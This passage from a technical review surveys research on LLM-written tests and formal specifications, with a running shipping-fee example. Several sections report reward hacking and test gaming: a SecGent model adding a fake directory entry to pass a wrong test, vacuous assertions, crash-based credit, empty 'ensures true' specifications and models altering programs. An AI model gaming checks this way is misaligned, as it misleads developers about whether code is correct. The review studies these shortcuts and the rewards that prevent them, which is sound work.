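In SciPy, a developer-written test later failed because of the fault in 36% of cases, compared with only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The median follow-up period for a test was between four and nine months, depending on the project.

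In a deliberately harsh simulation, the researchers let up to 24 of these faults build up in one program. By the end, generated tests still enforced 83–92% of them. The projects' tests caught at least 14–30%. This is a lower bound because some failures occurred only when several faults were present, and the researchers couldn't attribute those failures to a single fault.

### Changing code to satisfy a wrong test

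A wrong test can also make correct code worse if a model uses it to guide repairs. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gives an example from SecGent, a system that writes programs and tests of their behaviour and security. SecGent writes the tests from the task description before any code exists. If the program fails a test, the model gets the failure message and tries to repair the program. SecGent keeps the repair if the program now passes a test it had failed and still passes every test it had passed.

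One task asked for a function that returns the output of the command `ls -l`, which lists the contents of a directory. The first program correctly ran the command and returned its output, but a generated test required the directory's own name to appear in the list. To pass the test, the model changed the program to add a made-up entry with that name. SecGent kept the repair because both of its tests now passed, but the program failed the separate tests the researchers used to judge the result.

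The model wrote this test before the program existed, so the mistake didn't come from faulty code. But a fault-enforcing test could lead to a bad repair in the same way. If a developer corrected `fee` and the old test `fee(50) == 5` then failed, a coding agent whose only goal was to make the tests pass could put the fault back.

Such harm was uncommon in SecGent. Of the 291 repairs it kept across five models, 71 turned a program that wasn't both functional and secure into one that was, and only 11 did the opposite. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the strongest model, the figures were 16 and 1. The generated tests were therefore useful on balance, even though some were wrong. The 11 failures had various causes, including a security test that expected ten bytes of content from a space that could hold only five.

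### Tests from coding agents in real projects

Coding agents, which can edit files and run programs by themselves, now contribute many tests to real projects. One large comparison doesn't support the idea that they mainly try to raise coverage by adding tests that execute code without checking anything.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 accepted pull requests from 391 Java projects. Of these, 18,375 showed signs of an agent's involvement, and the rest appeared to be the work of people alone. The study compared the two groups within each project because agents were more common in projects that tested less.

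Among tests from pull requests with agent involvement, 6.4% lacked an oracle, such as an assertion, compared with 10.6% of tests from other pull requests. Part of that gap may reflect different coding styles, since the researchers didn't count assertions that a test delegates to a helper function, and people used helpers somewhat more often.

Eight of the nine structural traits tested, including the number of assertions and the use of conditional logic, did not differ significantly between the groups. In a typical project, tests with at least one assertion averaged 2.39 assertions in the agent group and 2.36 in the other.

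These results show that agents' tests usually check something and look much like other tests in the same project. They don't show that the tests are correct. The assertions `fee(50) == 5` and `fee(50) == 0` both contain an oracle and have the same structure, but they can't both be correct. The study didn't compare expected values with a specification or a reference implementation. It also included only accepted pull requests, so people may already have corrected or rejected the worst tests.

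The results don't suggest that agents are especially good at raising coverage either. When a pull request changed both the program and its tests, the researchers found no significant difference between agents' and people's tests in how much of the changed code they covered. When it changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 44.5% of the classes they ran, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. The second result is tentative because only 11 projects had test-only pull requests from both groups.

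Agents may also leave more of the maintenance to people. Pull requests with agent involvement added tests more often than others of the same size, but were less likely to change or delete existing ones. If that pattern continues, an incorrect assertion could stay in a project longer, though the study didn't examine this. Milanese and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but didn't check the updated behaviour. The agents relied on failures to find tests that needed attention, and a fault-enforcing test passes until someone fixes the fault.

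Another concern is that agents use too many mocks. A mock is a stand-in for something the code depends on, such as a database or a payment service. It makes a test faster and more predictable, but the test can pass even if the real dependency behaves differently from the mock.

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million changes made in 2025 to Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Agents added or edited tests in 23% of their changes, compared with 13% for everyone else. Among the changes that involved tests, agents added mocks in 36% of theirs, compared with 26% for everyone else.

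The Java study, by contrast, found no significant difference in how often the two groups' new tests created mocks, although its estimate was imprecise. The studies covered different languages and measured mocking differently. Hora and Robbes looked for names containing words such as "mock" or "fake" and pooled the results from all the projects, while Milanese and colleagues compared tests of the same length within each project. Agents may therefore appear to use more mocks in the pooled results partly because they work on projects where mocks are common. Neither study determined whether the mocks behaved like the real services they replaced or whether the tests that used them expected the right results.

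## Coverage as a training reward

People can ask a model for high coverage in the prompt, keep only the generated tests that add coverage, or train the model with coverage as part of its reward. A prompt affects one conversation, and a filter affects which tests are kept. Only training changes the model itself, so the model might continue to write tests that raise coverage when nobody has asked for it.

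To show that training created this tendency, a researcher would give the model the same neutral prompt before and after training and keep all the tests it wrote. Coverage should rise, and by more than in a second copy of the model trained with coverage removed from the reward. The rise must come from tests that reach more code, not just from more tests that run. The researcher would check both copies' assertions against a reference implementation to find out whether the tendency does harm.

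### Four rewards for the same tests

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model can therefore learn to score well without doing the intended job, which researchers call reward hacking.

The table applies four possible rewards to tests of `fee`, whose faulty version charges 5 for an order of exactly 50. The last reward gives one point to a test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the reference.

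| Test | Coverage alone | Coverage, if it passes on the faulty code | Coverage, if it passes on the reference | Rejects the faulty code, if it passes on the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `fee(50) == 0` | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| `fee(50) == 5` | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| `fee(10) == 0` | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `fee(50) >= 0` | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

A reward based only on coverage gives a test the same score whether its expected value is right or wrong, so it doesn't directly encourage correct assertions. It may affect them indirectly in longer tests, where a failed assertion stops the test and loses the coverage from later calls. A model could avoid that loss by writing expected values that match the code's output, loosening its assertions or leaving them out.

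If the test must also pass on the faulty code, the fault-enforcing test scores higher than the correct one. Requiring it to pass on the reference instead reverses that order, but the vacuous `fee(50) >= 0` still scores as well as `fee(50) == 0`. Only the last reward, which also requires the test to fail on wrong programs, separates them. The test must still pass on the reference, because `fee(10) == 0` also fails on the faulty code and would otherwise get the point. The result also depends on the choice of wrong programs. If one charged −5 for an order of 50, `fee(50) >= 0` would fail on it and get the point.

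*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, lists the results of running code as the main reward for generating tests. It lists coverage as a reward for fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and looks for crashes. Coverage suits fuzzing better than test generation because a fuzzer that only looks for crashes has no expected values to get wrong.

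### PyTester

Takerngsaksiri, Charakorn and colleagues (2024), in *PyTester*, trained a small model to write Python assertions from a description of a function, without seeing its code. Their reward can combine valid syntax, passing on a reference solution, and line coverage of that solution. The coverage part is:

coverage reward = s × e × a × coverage

Here s is 1 if the syntax is valid, e is 1 if the tests run without crashing, and a is 1 if every assertion passes on the reference. Each is 0 otherwise, so a single wrong assertion reduces the coverage reward to 0.

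The researchers tried seven combinations. These are some of the results on programming problems that they had kept out of training:

| Reward | Outputs with every assertion passing | Line coverage | Mutation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 35.6% | 34.4% | 26.9% |
| Syntax | 82.7% | 79.5% | 61.0% |
| Coverage | 86.9% | 82.0% | 56.5% |
| Syntax and coverage | 84.4% | 81.0% | 61.5% |
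| Passing and coverage | 67.8% | 65.4% | 51.0% |

The model trained on the coverage reward had the most correct outputs and the highest coverage, but its mutation score was 4.5 points lower than that of the model trained on syntax, possibly because it learned to write easy assertions. An easy assertion earns the same reward as a demanding one that executes the same lines, and it is less likely to lose that reward.

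Overall coverage rose because more outputs passed, so the results don't show that the model learned to seek coverage. In every row, coverage is slightly below the pass rate, apparently because failing outputs counted as zero. If so, dividing coverage by the pass rate gives the average coverage of the outputs that passed, which was 97% before training and 94% after training on the coverage reward.

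The syntax row is a reason for caution about small differences in the table. The syntax reward contains no information about correct results, yet it more than doubled the pass rate. Before training, the model often repeated assertions and broke off in the middle of the last one, so learning to finish properly may have helped a great deal. The model rewarded for both passing and coverage did worse than the one rewarded only for syntax, even though its reward had more to do with correctness. The table also doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

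### CVeDRL and the missed boundaries

In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave their model a problem description and a correct solution. A set of tests scored −2 if it crashed and −1.5 if an expected value was wrong. If it passed, its score was its branch coverage, from 0 to 1. There was a separate score for correct formatting.

They report that this linear coverage reward led the model to favour ordinary inputs and overlook many boundary conditions. They therefore replaced the coverage c with:

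(exp(αc) − 1) ÷ (exp(α) − 1)

The constant α controls how steeply the curve rises near full coverage. With α = 2, coverage of 0.5 scores 0.27, coverage of 0.9 scores 0.79 and full coverage scores 1. The last tenth of coverage therefore adds 0.21 to the reward, about twice as much as under the linear reward.

For the corrected `fee`, a test that calls only `fee(60)` takes one of the two branches and scores 0.27. Adding `fee(10)` raises the score to 1, a gain of 0.73 instead of 0.5. Those two calls already take both branches, so neither version of the reward gives the model a reason to try `fee(50)`. The new curve helps with a boundary value only when that value has its own branch. It also doesn't score the strength of the assertion, so a test asserting only that both fees are at least 0 would get full marks.

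Shi, Guo and colleagues measured the effect of the curve with and without another change, which raised the score for passing tests and reduced the penalty for wrong expected values when the code was complicated or hard to maintain. Their benchmarks were extended versions of MBPP and HumanEval.

| Coverage reward | MBPP+ branch coverage | MBPP+ wrong expected value | HumanEval+ branch coverage | HumanEval+ wrong expected value |
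| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 89.8% | 24.4% | 94.8% | 27.5% |
| Exponential | 96.8% | 26.9% | 97.4% | 18.9% |
| Linear, adjusted for difficulty | 92.1% | 15.2% | 94.6% | 13.1% |
| Exponential, adjusted for difficulty | 97.4% | 15.8% | 97.5% | 12.8% |

The exponential curve raised coverage in all four comparisons, which is better evidence than PyTester's that a reward can train a model to reach more branches. It had no consistent effect on how often expected values were wrong. With the difficulty adjustment, the error rate changed by less than one point on each benchmark. Rewarding coverage more strongly therefore doesn't have to make assertions worse, at least when the penalty for a wrong expected value is larger than the reward for full coverage.

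The model also wrote fewer assertions. With the difficulty adjustment, the exponential curve reduced the average from 3.9 to 2.4 on HumanEval+. Shi, Guo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids extra assertions because each one might fail, and they present the shorter tests as an advantage. But a test with fewer assertions is also more likely to pass, even if each assertion is no more accurate. On HumanEval+, 86% of CVeDRL's tests passed, compared with 81% of GPT-4o's, which averaged 5.4 assertions. If a test counts as passing only when all its assertions pass, and mistakes are independent, then about 94% of CVeDRL's assertions were correct and about 96% of GPT-4o's. On MBPP+, where CVeDRL's pass rate was 18 points higher than GPT-4o's, the same calculation gives 94% and 93%.

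The paper also calculates how reliable an assertion must be for a passing test to count as evidence that a program is right. Let p be the probability that the assertion is correct, and let c be the probability that the test runs the faulty part of a wrong program. A right program passes with probability p. A wrong program fails only if the test runs the fault and the assertion is correct, so it passes with probability 1 − pc. A pass is evidence in the program's favour if p > 1 − pc, which rearranges to:

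p > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If c is 0.5, more than two-thirds of assertions must be correct. Even if c is 1, more than half must be, so coverage can't make up for assertions that are wrong half the time. The calculation uses branch coverage as an estimate of c, but this estimate can be far too high. For example, the calls `fee(60)` and `fee(10)` cover every branch of the faulty `fee` but can't trigger its fault. The calculation also assumes that every incorrect assertion passes on a wrong program, which is true of `fee(50) == 5` but not of `fee(10) == 0`.

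PyTester and CVeDRL reward coverage only when the tests also pass on trusted code, so their results can't show how often assertions would be wrong if the reward were for coverage alone.

### Rewarding tests that reject wrong programs

Mutants are an easy source of wrong programs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, had a model write tests one at a time and rewarded each one for killing mutants that all the earlier tests had missed. A test that failed on the original code received a penalty and ended the sequence. A test that passed but killed no new mutants also received a penalty, which grew as the suite got longer.

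Each part of the reward guards against a different shortcut. When the researchers gave credit for mutants that earlier tests had already killed, the model wrote simple, repetitive tests, and the mutation score on HumanEval+ fell from 74% to 65%. When they removed the penalty for redundant tests, the average suite grew from 6.1 tests to 14.2. They also gave extra credit for specific assertions, such as exact comparisons, but capped it so that the model couldn't score well just by writing many assertions. They don't report how the model behaved without the cap.

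Training improved the tests' strength much more than their correctness. Zhu and colleagues started from CodeRM-8B, a model already trained to write tests. On HumanEval+, the mutation score rose from 46% to 74%, but the pass rate on the reference rose only from 71% to 75%.

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, used a model that writes the whole suite at once. The main part of the reward is:

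quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference + 0.8 × mutation score

The reward gave coverage no weight because a model could exploit it with assertions such as `f(x) is not None`, which run the code and check almost nothing. The researchers anticipated this exploit rather than observing it in training. Statement coverage still rose from 22% to 63% on their main benchmark of Python functions from public code, probably in part because killing a mutant requires running it.

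Under these weights, the model can also score higher by attempting demanding tests and getting some of them wrong. A suite in which every test is right and which kills 40% of the mutants scores 0.52, while one in which half the tests are wrong but the others kill 60% scores 0.58.

The results fit that incentive. One part of the training gives each test separate credit for the mutants it was the first to kill, and penalises tests that fail on the reference. Adding it raised the mutation score from 41% to 50%, but the share of tests that passed on the reference fell from 77% to 69%. The researchers also applied the full reward to three sizes of model:

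| Model size, in parameters | Passed on the reference, before → after | Mutation score, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 27.6% → 68.8% | 14.5% → 49.9% |
| 9 billion | 38.3% → 64.2% | 19.8% → 54.3% |
| 27 billion | 54.6% → 60.1% | 30.5% → 61.0% |

The largest model wrote the most correct tests before training and the fewest after it, although its tests then killed the most mutants. Some of the failures came from invalid suites rather than wrong assertions, since about 15% of the smallest model's suites were invalid and scored zero. Even so, a team using the largest model would have to deal with two failing tests in every five. A larger weight on passing might change the balance between correct tests and killed mutants, but Huang, Harman and colleagues don't report trying one.

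### Training on faulty code

In CVeDRL, MIST-RL and Ockhamareto, the model's input includes code that the training treats as correct. An assertion that copies the code's behaviour is then always right, and the reward encourages copying. If a developer later gives the trained model a faulty `fee`, the model copies the fault into the assertion `fee(50) == 5`. Mutants of the correct code don't discourage copying, because assertions that accurately copy the correct code's output are good at killing them. PyTester's model can't learn to copy in this way because its input contains only the description.

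Another solution is to train on faulty code and score the tests against a correct version. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, gave models a problem description and an incorrect solution submitted to a programming contest. The model supplied one input and its expected output. It earned one point if the correct and incorrect solutions gave different results for that input, and another if the expected output was right. Under this reward, `fee(50) == 0` scores 2, `fee(10) == 0` scores 0, and both `fee(50) == 5` and `fee(10) == 5` score 1.

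They compared an untrained 7-billion-parameter model with one trained by a standard method and one trained by their own method, SCALF. The last two columns are calculated from their results on 437 contest tasks.

| Model | Input triggers the fault | Test reveals the fault | Right output, if the input triggers the fault | Right output, if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 22.9% | 11.0% | 48% | 37% |
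| Standard training | 37.3% | 25.2% | 67% | 90% |
| SCALF | 41.2% | 28.8% | 70% | almost 100% |

Following the faulty code gives the right output only for inputs that don't trigger the fault. Training made the model almost perfect on those inputs and left it wrong 30% of the time on the others. This suggests that the model still relied heavily on the code, although the correct outputs may also be harder to work out for inputs that trigger faults. A model trained and judged only on output correctness would look excellent, with 87% of its outputs right, even though fewer than 30% of its tests revealed the fault.

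When a test has a useful input but the wrong expected value, as in `fee(50) == 5`, SCALF uses the correct output from the reference to guide the model instead of only lowering the score. When the researchers added this step to standard training, 30% of the cases in which the model had made this mistake became fully correct, and 13% stopped triggering the fault. SCALF also has a second model score the steps of the reasoning. Gan and colleagues count those scores only when the finished test has a useful input and the correct expected value, because the first model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well but leads to bad tests.

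*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to an agent that fixes bugs in real projects and writes a test for its own fix. If the agent misunderstands the problem, its test can contain the same mistake as its fix and so accept the fix. The agent was rewarded for correct fixes and for tests that rejected wrong ones. The wrong fixes were altered copies of the agent's fix and failed attempts from other runs, all of which the project's evaluation tests had rejected. The penalty was 0.5 for a test that accepted a wrong fix and 0.25 for one that rejected a correct fix.

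They then ran the tests from differently trained agents on the same collection of right and wrong fixes:

| Training | Wrong fixes rejected | Right fixes accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of earlier attempts | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Reward for correct fixes only | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Full reward | 87.4% | 80.0% |

The improvement in the last column shows that the tests didn't just become stricter. The median test had no assertions before any of this training and 11 after the full training.

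Crashing was another shortcut, because a test that crashes on every program appears to reject every wrong one. Mohsin and colleagues therefore gave no credit for uncaught errors. When they gave credit for these errors, the share of bugs that the agent fixed at the first attempt fell from 43.0% to 39.6%. The reward also gave extra credit to individual assertions that caught wrong fixes, but did not penalise assertions that rejected correct ones. In a separate experiment, adding that penalty raised the share of correct fixes accepted from 78% to 84%.

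The agent's tests were best at catching the kinds of error used in training. They rejected 91% of mutants with those kinds of error, 84% of mutants with new kinds, and 74% of wrong fixes written by other models.

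## Checking assertions against a specification

When an assertion like `fee(50) == 5` copies a fault in the code, the test passes, but checking the assertion against a written specification can expose the error. This check has four steps.

1. Get a statement of what the program should do from a source other than its code, such as a requirement, the documentation or the person who asked for the feature.
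2. Use it to work out the expected values for particular inputs, or write a postcondition, which is a checkable condition that the result must meet for every input.
3. Compare each generated assertion with those values or that condition.
4. Test the specification itself. It should accept answers that a person knows to be right and reject answers that are deliberately wrong.

### The shipping rule as a postcondition

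The shop's rule becomes the postcondition "the result is 0 if the total is at least 50, otherwise 5". In Python, this can be a function that takes an order total and a proposed fee:

```python
def fee_ok(total, result):
    if total >= 50:
        return result == 0
    return result == 5
```

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tests how well language models write postconditions. It prompts the models to state each condition in English before coding it.

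A tool checks the assertion `fee(50) == 5` by evaluating `fee_ok(50, 5)`, which returns false, so the assertion is wrong. Because the tool never runs `fee`, the fault in `fee` can't affect the result.

| Assertion | "0 if total is at least 50, otherwise 5" | "At least 0" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `fee(50) == 0` | accepts | accepts |
| `fee(50) == 5` | rejects | accepts |
| `fee(10) == 0` | rejects | accepts |

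The weaker postcondition in the last column holds for the correct function, but it accepts all three assertions, so it can't distinguish the right one from the wrong ones.

A stricter check requires the postcondition to imply the assertion. The postcondition "at least 0" allows a fee of 0, 5 or 500, so all three assertions fail this check. A person knows that `fee(50) == 0` is right, so its failure shows that the postcondition is too weak. The stricter check also works for loose assertions such as `fee(50) >= 0`, which have no single expected result to put into `fee_ok`.

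The postcondition can contain the same mistake as the program. If the postcondition used `total > 50`, `fee_ok(50, 5)` would return true and the wrong assertion would pass the check. Two examples at the boundary would catch this, because `fee_ok` should return true for an order of 50 with a fee of 0 and false for the same order with a fee of 5.

### Requirements without code

A model can't copy a fault from code it hasn't been given. In an experiment on ten real bugs, Ma gave the models only the written requirement and the names and types they needed to write code that compiles. Ma then compared each generated oracle's verdicts with those of an oracle written by hand from the same requirement.

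DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average accuracy, at 89%, followed by Llama 3 at 87% and Qwen3 at 84%. Gemma 3n reached 71% and Mistral 7B 66%. All five did badly on a bug that involved choosing a numeric type based on the number of digits.

Ma also had ChatGPT rate how ambiguous each requirement was, and found no clear link between ambiguity and accuracy. Every model got a perfect score on a time-zone bug whose requirement was among the most ambiguous, while no model got one on a whitespace bug with the clearest requirement. But with only ten bugs, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

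A general rating may also be the wrong measure, because a tester needs to know whether the specification covers the specific case in the assertion. "Large orders ship free" doesn't establish whether an order of 50 ships free, so a model asked for the expected fee has to guess. The correct verdict on `fee(50) == 0` is "undecided", and someone has to ask the shop which orders count as large.

### What documentation contributes

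Many projects have no requirements document but do have comments. Hossain, Taylor and Dwyer (2024), in *Doc2OracLL*, give an example from the date library Joda-Time. According to its documentation, one method should raise an error when the caller supplies an unknown time zone, but the faulty code returns null. A model given the code wrote an assertion that the result is null, but when given only the documentation, it wrote one that checks for the error.

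Researchers trained ten small models to fill in missing assertions in tests. The table shows how often the generated assertion exactly matched the original, averaged over the ten models, and how many Defects4J bugs three of the models found.

| Prompt | Exact matches | Bugs found by each of three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test prefix only | 58.0% | 59, 58, 62 |
| Prefix and documentation | 78.1% | 67, 63, 68 |
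| Prefix and the method's code | 79.9% | 62, 68, 62 |
| Prefix, code and documentation | 80.8% | 63, 73, 65 |

Documentation was about as useful as code, so the code could be left out with little loss. But the 20-point rise in exact matches is weak evidence that the models used the method's intended behavior, because giving them just the method's name and types raised matches to 79.0%. Much of the gain may come from knowing which method to check.

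The models also found most of the bugs without documentation or code, probably in part because some faulty programs crash before they reach the assertion. In one of the paper's examples, the test calls a method that raises an error in the faulty version, so any assertion that passes on the fixed version counts as finding the bug.

The documentation wasn't always independent of the code. For 86 of the 374 bug samples, developers had written no documentation, so Hossain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate it from the method. On the other 288, adding documentation helped three models find 6, 6 and 3 more bugs, while two other models found no more.

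In the original training collection, 60% of the samples had no documentation. Vague documentation can also do harm. The researchers examined 229 cases in which adding documentation turned a matching assertion into a different one. The new assertion was still correct in 85 of them. The researchers attributed 56% of the other 144 cases to vague or incomplete text and 15% to irrelevant text. One comment read "isophote flow???" and several said only "DOCUMENT ME!".

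The most useful parts of the documentation were the general description and the note on what the method returns. When both were removed, matches fell to 54%, lower than with no documentation at all, probably because these models had learned to rely on documentation. Removing the notes on parameters or errors made almost no difference. It therefore makes sense for a developer with little time to describe the return value first.

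*AugmenTest* (2025) also infers assertions from documentation and developer comments. Its four prompt variants differ in how much class information they include and whether the tool retrieves it from a database. According to Ma, the best variant, which listed all the methods in the class, got up to 30% of assertions right on 142 Java classes, compared with 8.2% for the older tool TOGA. The retrieval variants did worse.

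### Leaving out the code has a price

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) had models turn comments into postconditions, a task it calls nl2postcond. The postconditions distinguished the faulty code from the fixed code for 64 real bugs in Java projects. Hossain and colleagues counted 47 bugs that GPT-4 caught when its prompt included the faulty code and 35 when it didn't.

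That seems to conflict with *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, in which models wrote far fewer correct tests when a good description came with faulty code. The descriptions may explain the difference. A textbook problem normally states everything the function must do, while a comment in a real project is often written for a reader who can see the rest of the class.

*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* offers another explanation. It gave two models test prefixes that triggered real bugs and counted how many of the finished tests revealed those bugs. The last column is calculated from the paper's averages.

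| Prompt | Compiled | Revealed the bug | Revealed it, of those that compiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test prefix only | 49% | 41% | 83% |
| Prefix and faulty method | 59% | 40% | 68% |
| Prefix and faulty class | 76% | 54% | 70% |

Showing the models the whole faulty class gave the best overall result, apparently because it helped them write code that compiles. Among the tests that compiled, those written without seeing any code were the most likely to reveal the bug. Selection could explain some of that difference, since the tests that compile without extra context may be the easy ones.

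A sensible compromise is to include the names, types and documentation of the methods a test may call but leave out their bodies. Richter and Wehrheim (2025) do much the same in *Beyond Postconditions* when they look for bugs in existing projects, because models otherwise tend to call functions that don't exist.

### Correct postconditions that miss faults

Like an assertion, a postcondition can be correct and still check very little. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, measured the correctness and completeness of postconditions for 420 methods from real Python and Java projects. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if it held whenever the project's tests ran the method, and as complete if it was correct and every mutant of the method violated it. Methods had about 24 mutants on average.

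GPT-5's postconditions were correct in 48% of attempts and complete in 26%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's were correct in 63% but complete in only 21%. With five attempts, GPT-5 had an 80% chance of producing at least one correct set and a 45% chance of producing a complete one.

More than half of the incorrect postconditions in a sample of 50 misused the specification language. A short guide to its grammar raised Claude's correctness to 81%, but completeness only to 28%. The incomplete sets mostly specified too little about the returned value, which was often just a number or a true-or-false answer. A postcondition might give only the value's type or a broad range, such as "at least 0" for `fee`.

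When Claude saw only the code, its postconditions were complete for 39% of methods under 20 lines but only 8% of those with 40 lines or more. These figures measure agreement with the existing code, which Zhang and Zhai assumed was correct.

### Proving that code meets a specification

Running `fee_ok` on a few orders checks only those orders. A prover can check all of them at once. It works on a statement called a Hoare triple, which has a precondition, a piece of code and a postcondition. The triple is true if, whenever the precondition holds before the code runs, the postcondition holds afterwards. For the shop, it could be:

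{total ≥ 0} result = fee(total) {result is 0 if total ≥ 50, otherwise 5}

The prover translates the triple into logic and searches for an input that would make it false. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved the triple. Otherwise it may report a counterexample or stop without an answer. For the faulty `fee`, a total of 50 is a counterexample, and the prover can find it even if nobody thought to test that value. If the postcondition were "result is at least 0", however, the prover would accept the faulty function as correct.

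The precondition matters because a prover will try inputs that the function was not meant to handle. Richter and Wehrheim give the example of a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number. According to its documentation, the number must be greater than 1 and not prime. A model asked only for a postcondition omitted this requirement, so the checking tool falsely reported a bug for the input 1.

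Researchers compared postconditions alone with full contracts, which also contain preconditions, on an extended version of HumanEval. The models saw the documentation but not the solution. Ordinary tests showed little difference between the two. For GPT-5, 87% of the postconditions and 89% of the contracts held on the test inputs. When a tool could search all inputs, only 13% of the postconditions passed, compared with 81% of the contracts. Passing meant that the tool found no violation of the contract or of the problem's own input rules within 60 seconds, which isn't quite a proof.

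Sound contracts still missed faults. For 68 of the 164 problems, at least one of GPT-5's ten attempts produced a contract that let the tool catch every faulty variant.

### Using tests to check the specification

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover. It requires preconditions and postconditions, plus hints such as loop invariants, facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) removed all of these annotations from 110 small Dafny programs and had models write them again. The models could see the code, a comment describing its purpose, and tests.

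To check a test, Dafny ignores the method's body and tries to prove each assertion from the precondition and postcondition alone. This is the stricter check from the shipping example, in which the postcondition must imply the assertion. Tests can therefore fail even when the method satisfies its postcondition, because the postcondition is too weak to prove the assertions.

This happened in 7 of the 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 that the researchers examined. One program searched a list and returned the position of a value, or −1 if the value was absent. The first postconditions described what a result of −1 or a valid position meant, but did not exclude other results, such as −2. Dafny verified the method but couldn't prove any of the test assertions. Adding the allowed range of results to the postconditions fixed the problem.

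In another attempt, the model made the postcondition too strong. The comment allowed the method to return the position of any match, but the code returned the first one, and the model copied that behavior into the postcondition as a requirement. Dafny verified the method, and the ordinary tests passed. To catch this kind of copying, Faria and colleagues used assertions that should fail. For example, if a list has the value 3 at positions 0 and 3, Dafny shouldn't be able to prove that a search for 3 returns 0. If it can, the specification requires more than the comment does.

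Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that verified for 108 of the 110 programs within eight attempts. The researchers compared the preconditions and postconditions for all 110 programs with those written by experts, and they were logically equivalent for 106. One of the other four programs had a postcondition that was too strong, and three had preconditions that were too weak. Claude corrected all four after seeing which assertions should have failed.

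This is much better than the completeness scores in PostcondBench, but the programs were short, and each came with a clear comment and trusted tests that a person had prepared. If a model had written the tests too, a disagreement would show only that the test or the specification was wrong, and someone would have to check the requirement to find out which.

### Empty specifications that verify

A tool that keeps any specification the prover accepts has the same problem as coverage, because the easiest specification to verify is one that doesn't constrain the code. In Java and Dafny, a programmer can write the postcondition `ensures true`, which every result satisfies. A precondition that no input can meet has the same effect, because it leaves the prover no cases to check.

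*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 Java method specifications that a prover had accepted. Language models had written most of them. Almost 23% had no postcondition, and in another 5.6% the model had changed the program.

Houdini, an older tool that generates many candidate conditions and deletes those the prover can refute, had the highest verification rate, at 94% on one benchmark. But the prover cannot refute preconditions, so contradictory ones remained. In 91% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input.

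Spec-Harness tests a specification on input-output pairs known to be correct. It replaces the method's body with one of these pairs and uses the prover to check whether the pair satisfies the postcondition. Then it alters the output and checks whether the new pair violates the postcondition. It tests the precondition separately, on valid and invalid inputs.

Suppose the known correct pairs for the corrected `fee` are an order of 50 with a fee of 0 and an order of 49 with a fee of 5. Changing each fee by 1 or 2 in either direction gives eight wrong pairs, and an order of 49 with a fee of 0 makes a ninth. "Result is at least 0" accepts both correct pairs but rejects only the two wrong pairs with negative fees, so its completeness is 2 of 9, or 22%. The shop's full rule rejects all nine.

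Misu and colleagues called a specification adequate if it accepted at least 75% of the correct pairs and rejected at least 75% of the wrong ones. Only 36% of the verified specifications met this standard, and almost none of Houdini's did. The measure matched two human raters' judgement on only 67 of 100 specifications. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs.

They also let three coding agents see these scores while writing specifications, then tested the final specifications on a separate set of pairs. The table shows the share of tasks on two benchmarks that ended with a verified, adequate specification.

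| Agent | SpecGenBench, without → with scores | FormalBench sample, without → with scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 52% → 62% | 23% → 28% |
| Codex | 60% → 75% | 25% → 41% |
| VeriAct | 57% → 63% | 25% → 28% |

Every figure rose, but only Codex's two gains and Claude Code's gain on SpecGenBench were statistically significant. The scores also made tasks take 1.4 to 2.2 times as long, and Claude Code verified fewer specifications overall. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls per task.

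### Penalising empty specifications in training

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, used a similar test as a training reward. Their models received Dafny programs without annotations and wrote specifications for them. The reward had four parts:

reward = 0.05 if the output is a usable file + 0.15 if it compiles + 0.30 if it verifies + 0.50 × share of wrong outputs rejected

A specification must verify before it can earn the last part of the reward. Under this formula alone, `ensures true` would score 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but didn't verify would score 0.20. The model could therefore learn to prefer empty specifications. To prevent this, SpecRL gives obviously empty specifications a total reward of 0. It does the same for outputs that change the program or make the prover assume something without proof.

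The penalty doesn't apply to a postcondition that is merely weak, such as "result is at least 0". On the nine wrong pairs above, that postcondition would score 0.61 and the full rule would score 1, so the model still gains by making its specification more precise.

On the main benchmark, about 5.4% of the largest model's attempts verified before SpecRL training and 10.4% afterwards. This model has 7 billion parameters. The average share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 18% to 24%. That average must include specifications that didn't verify, since it is larger than the share that did.

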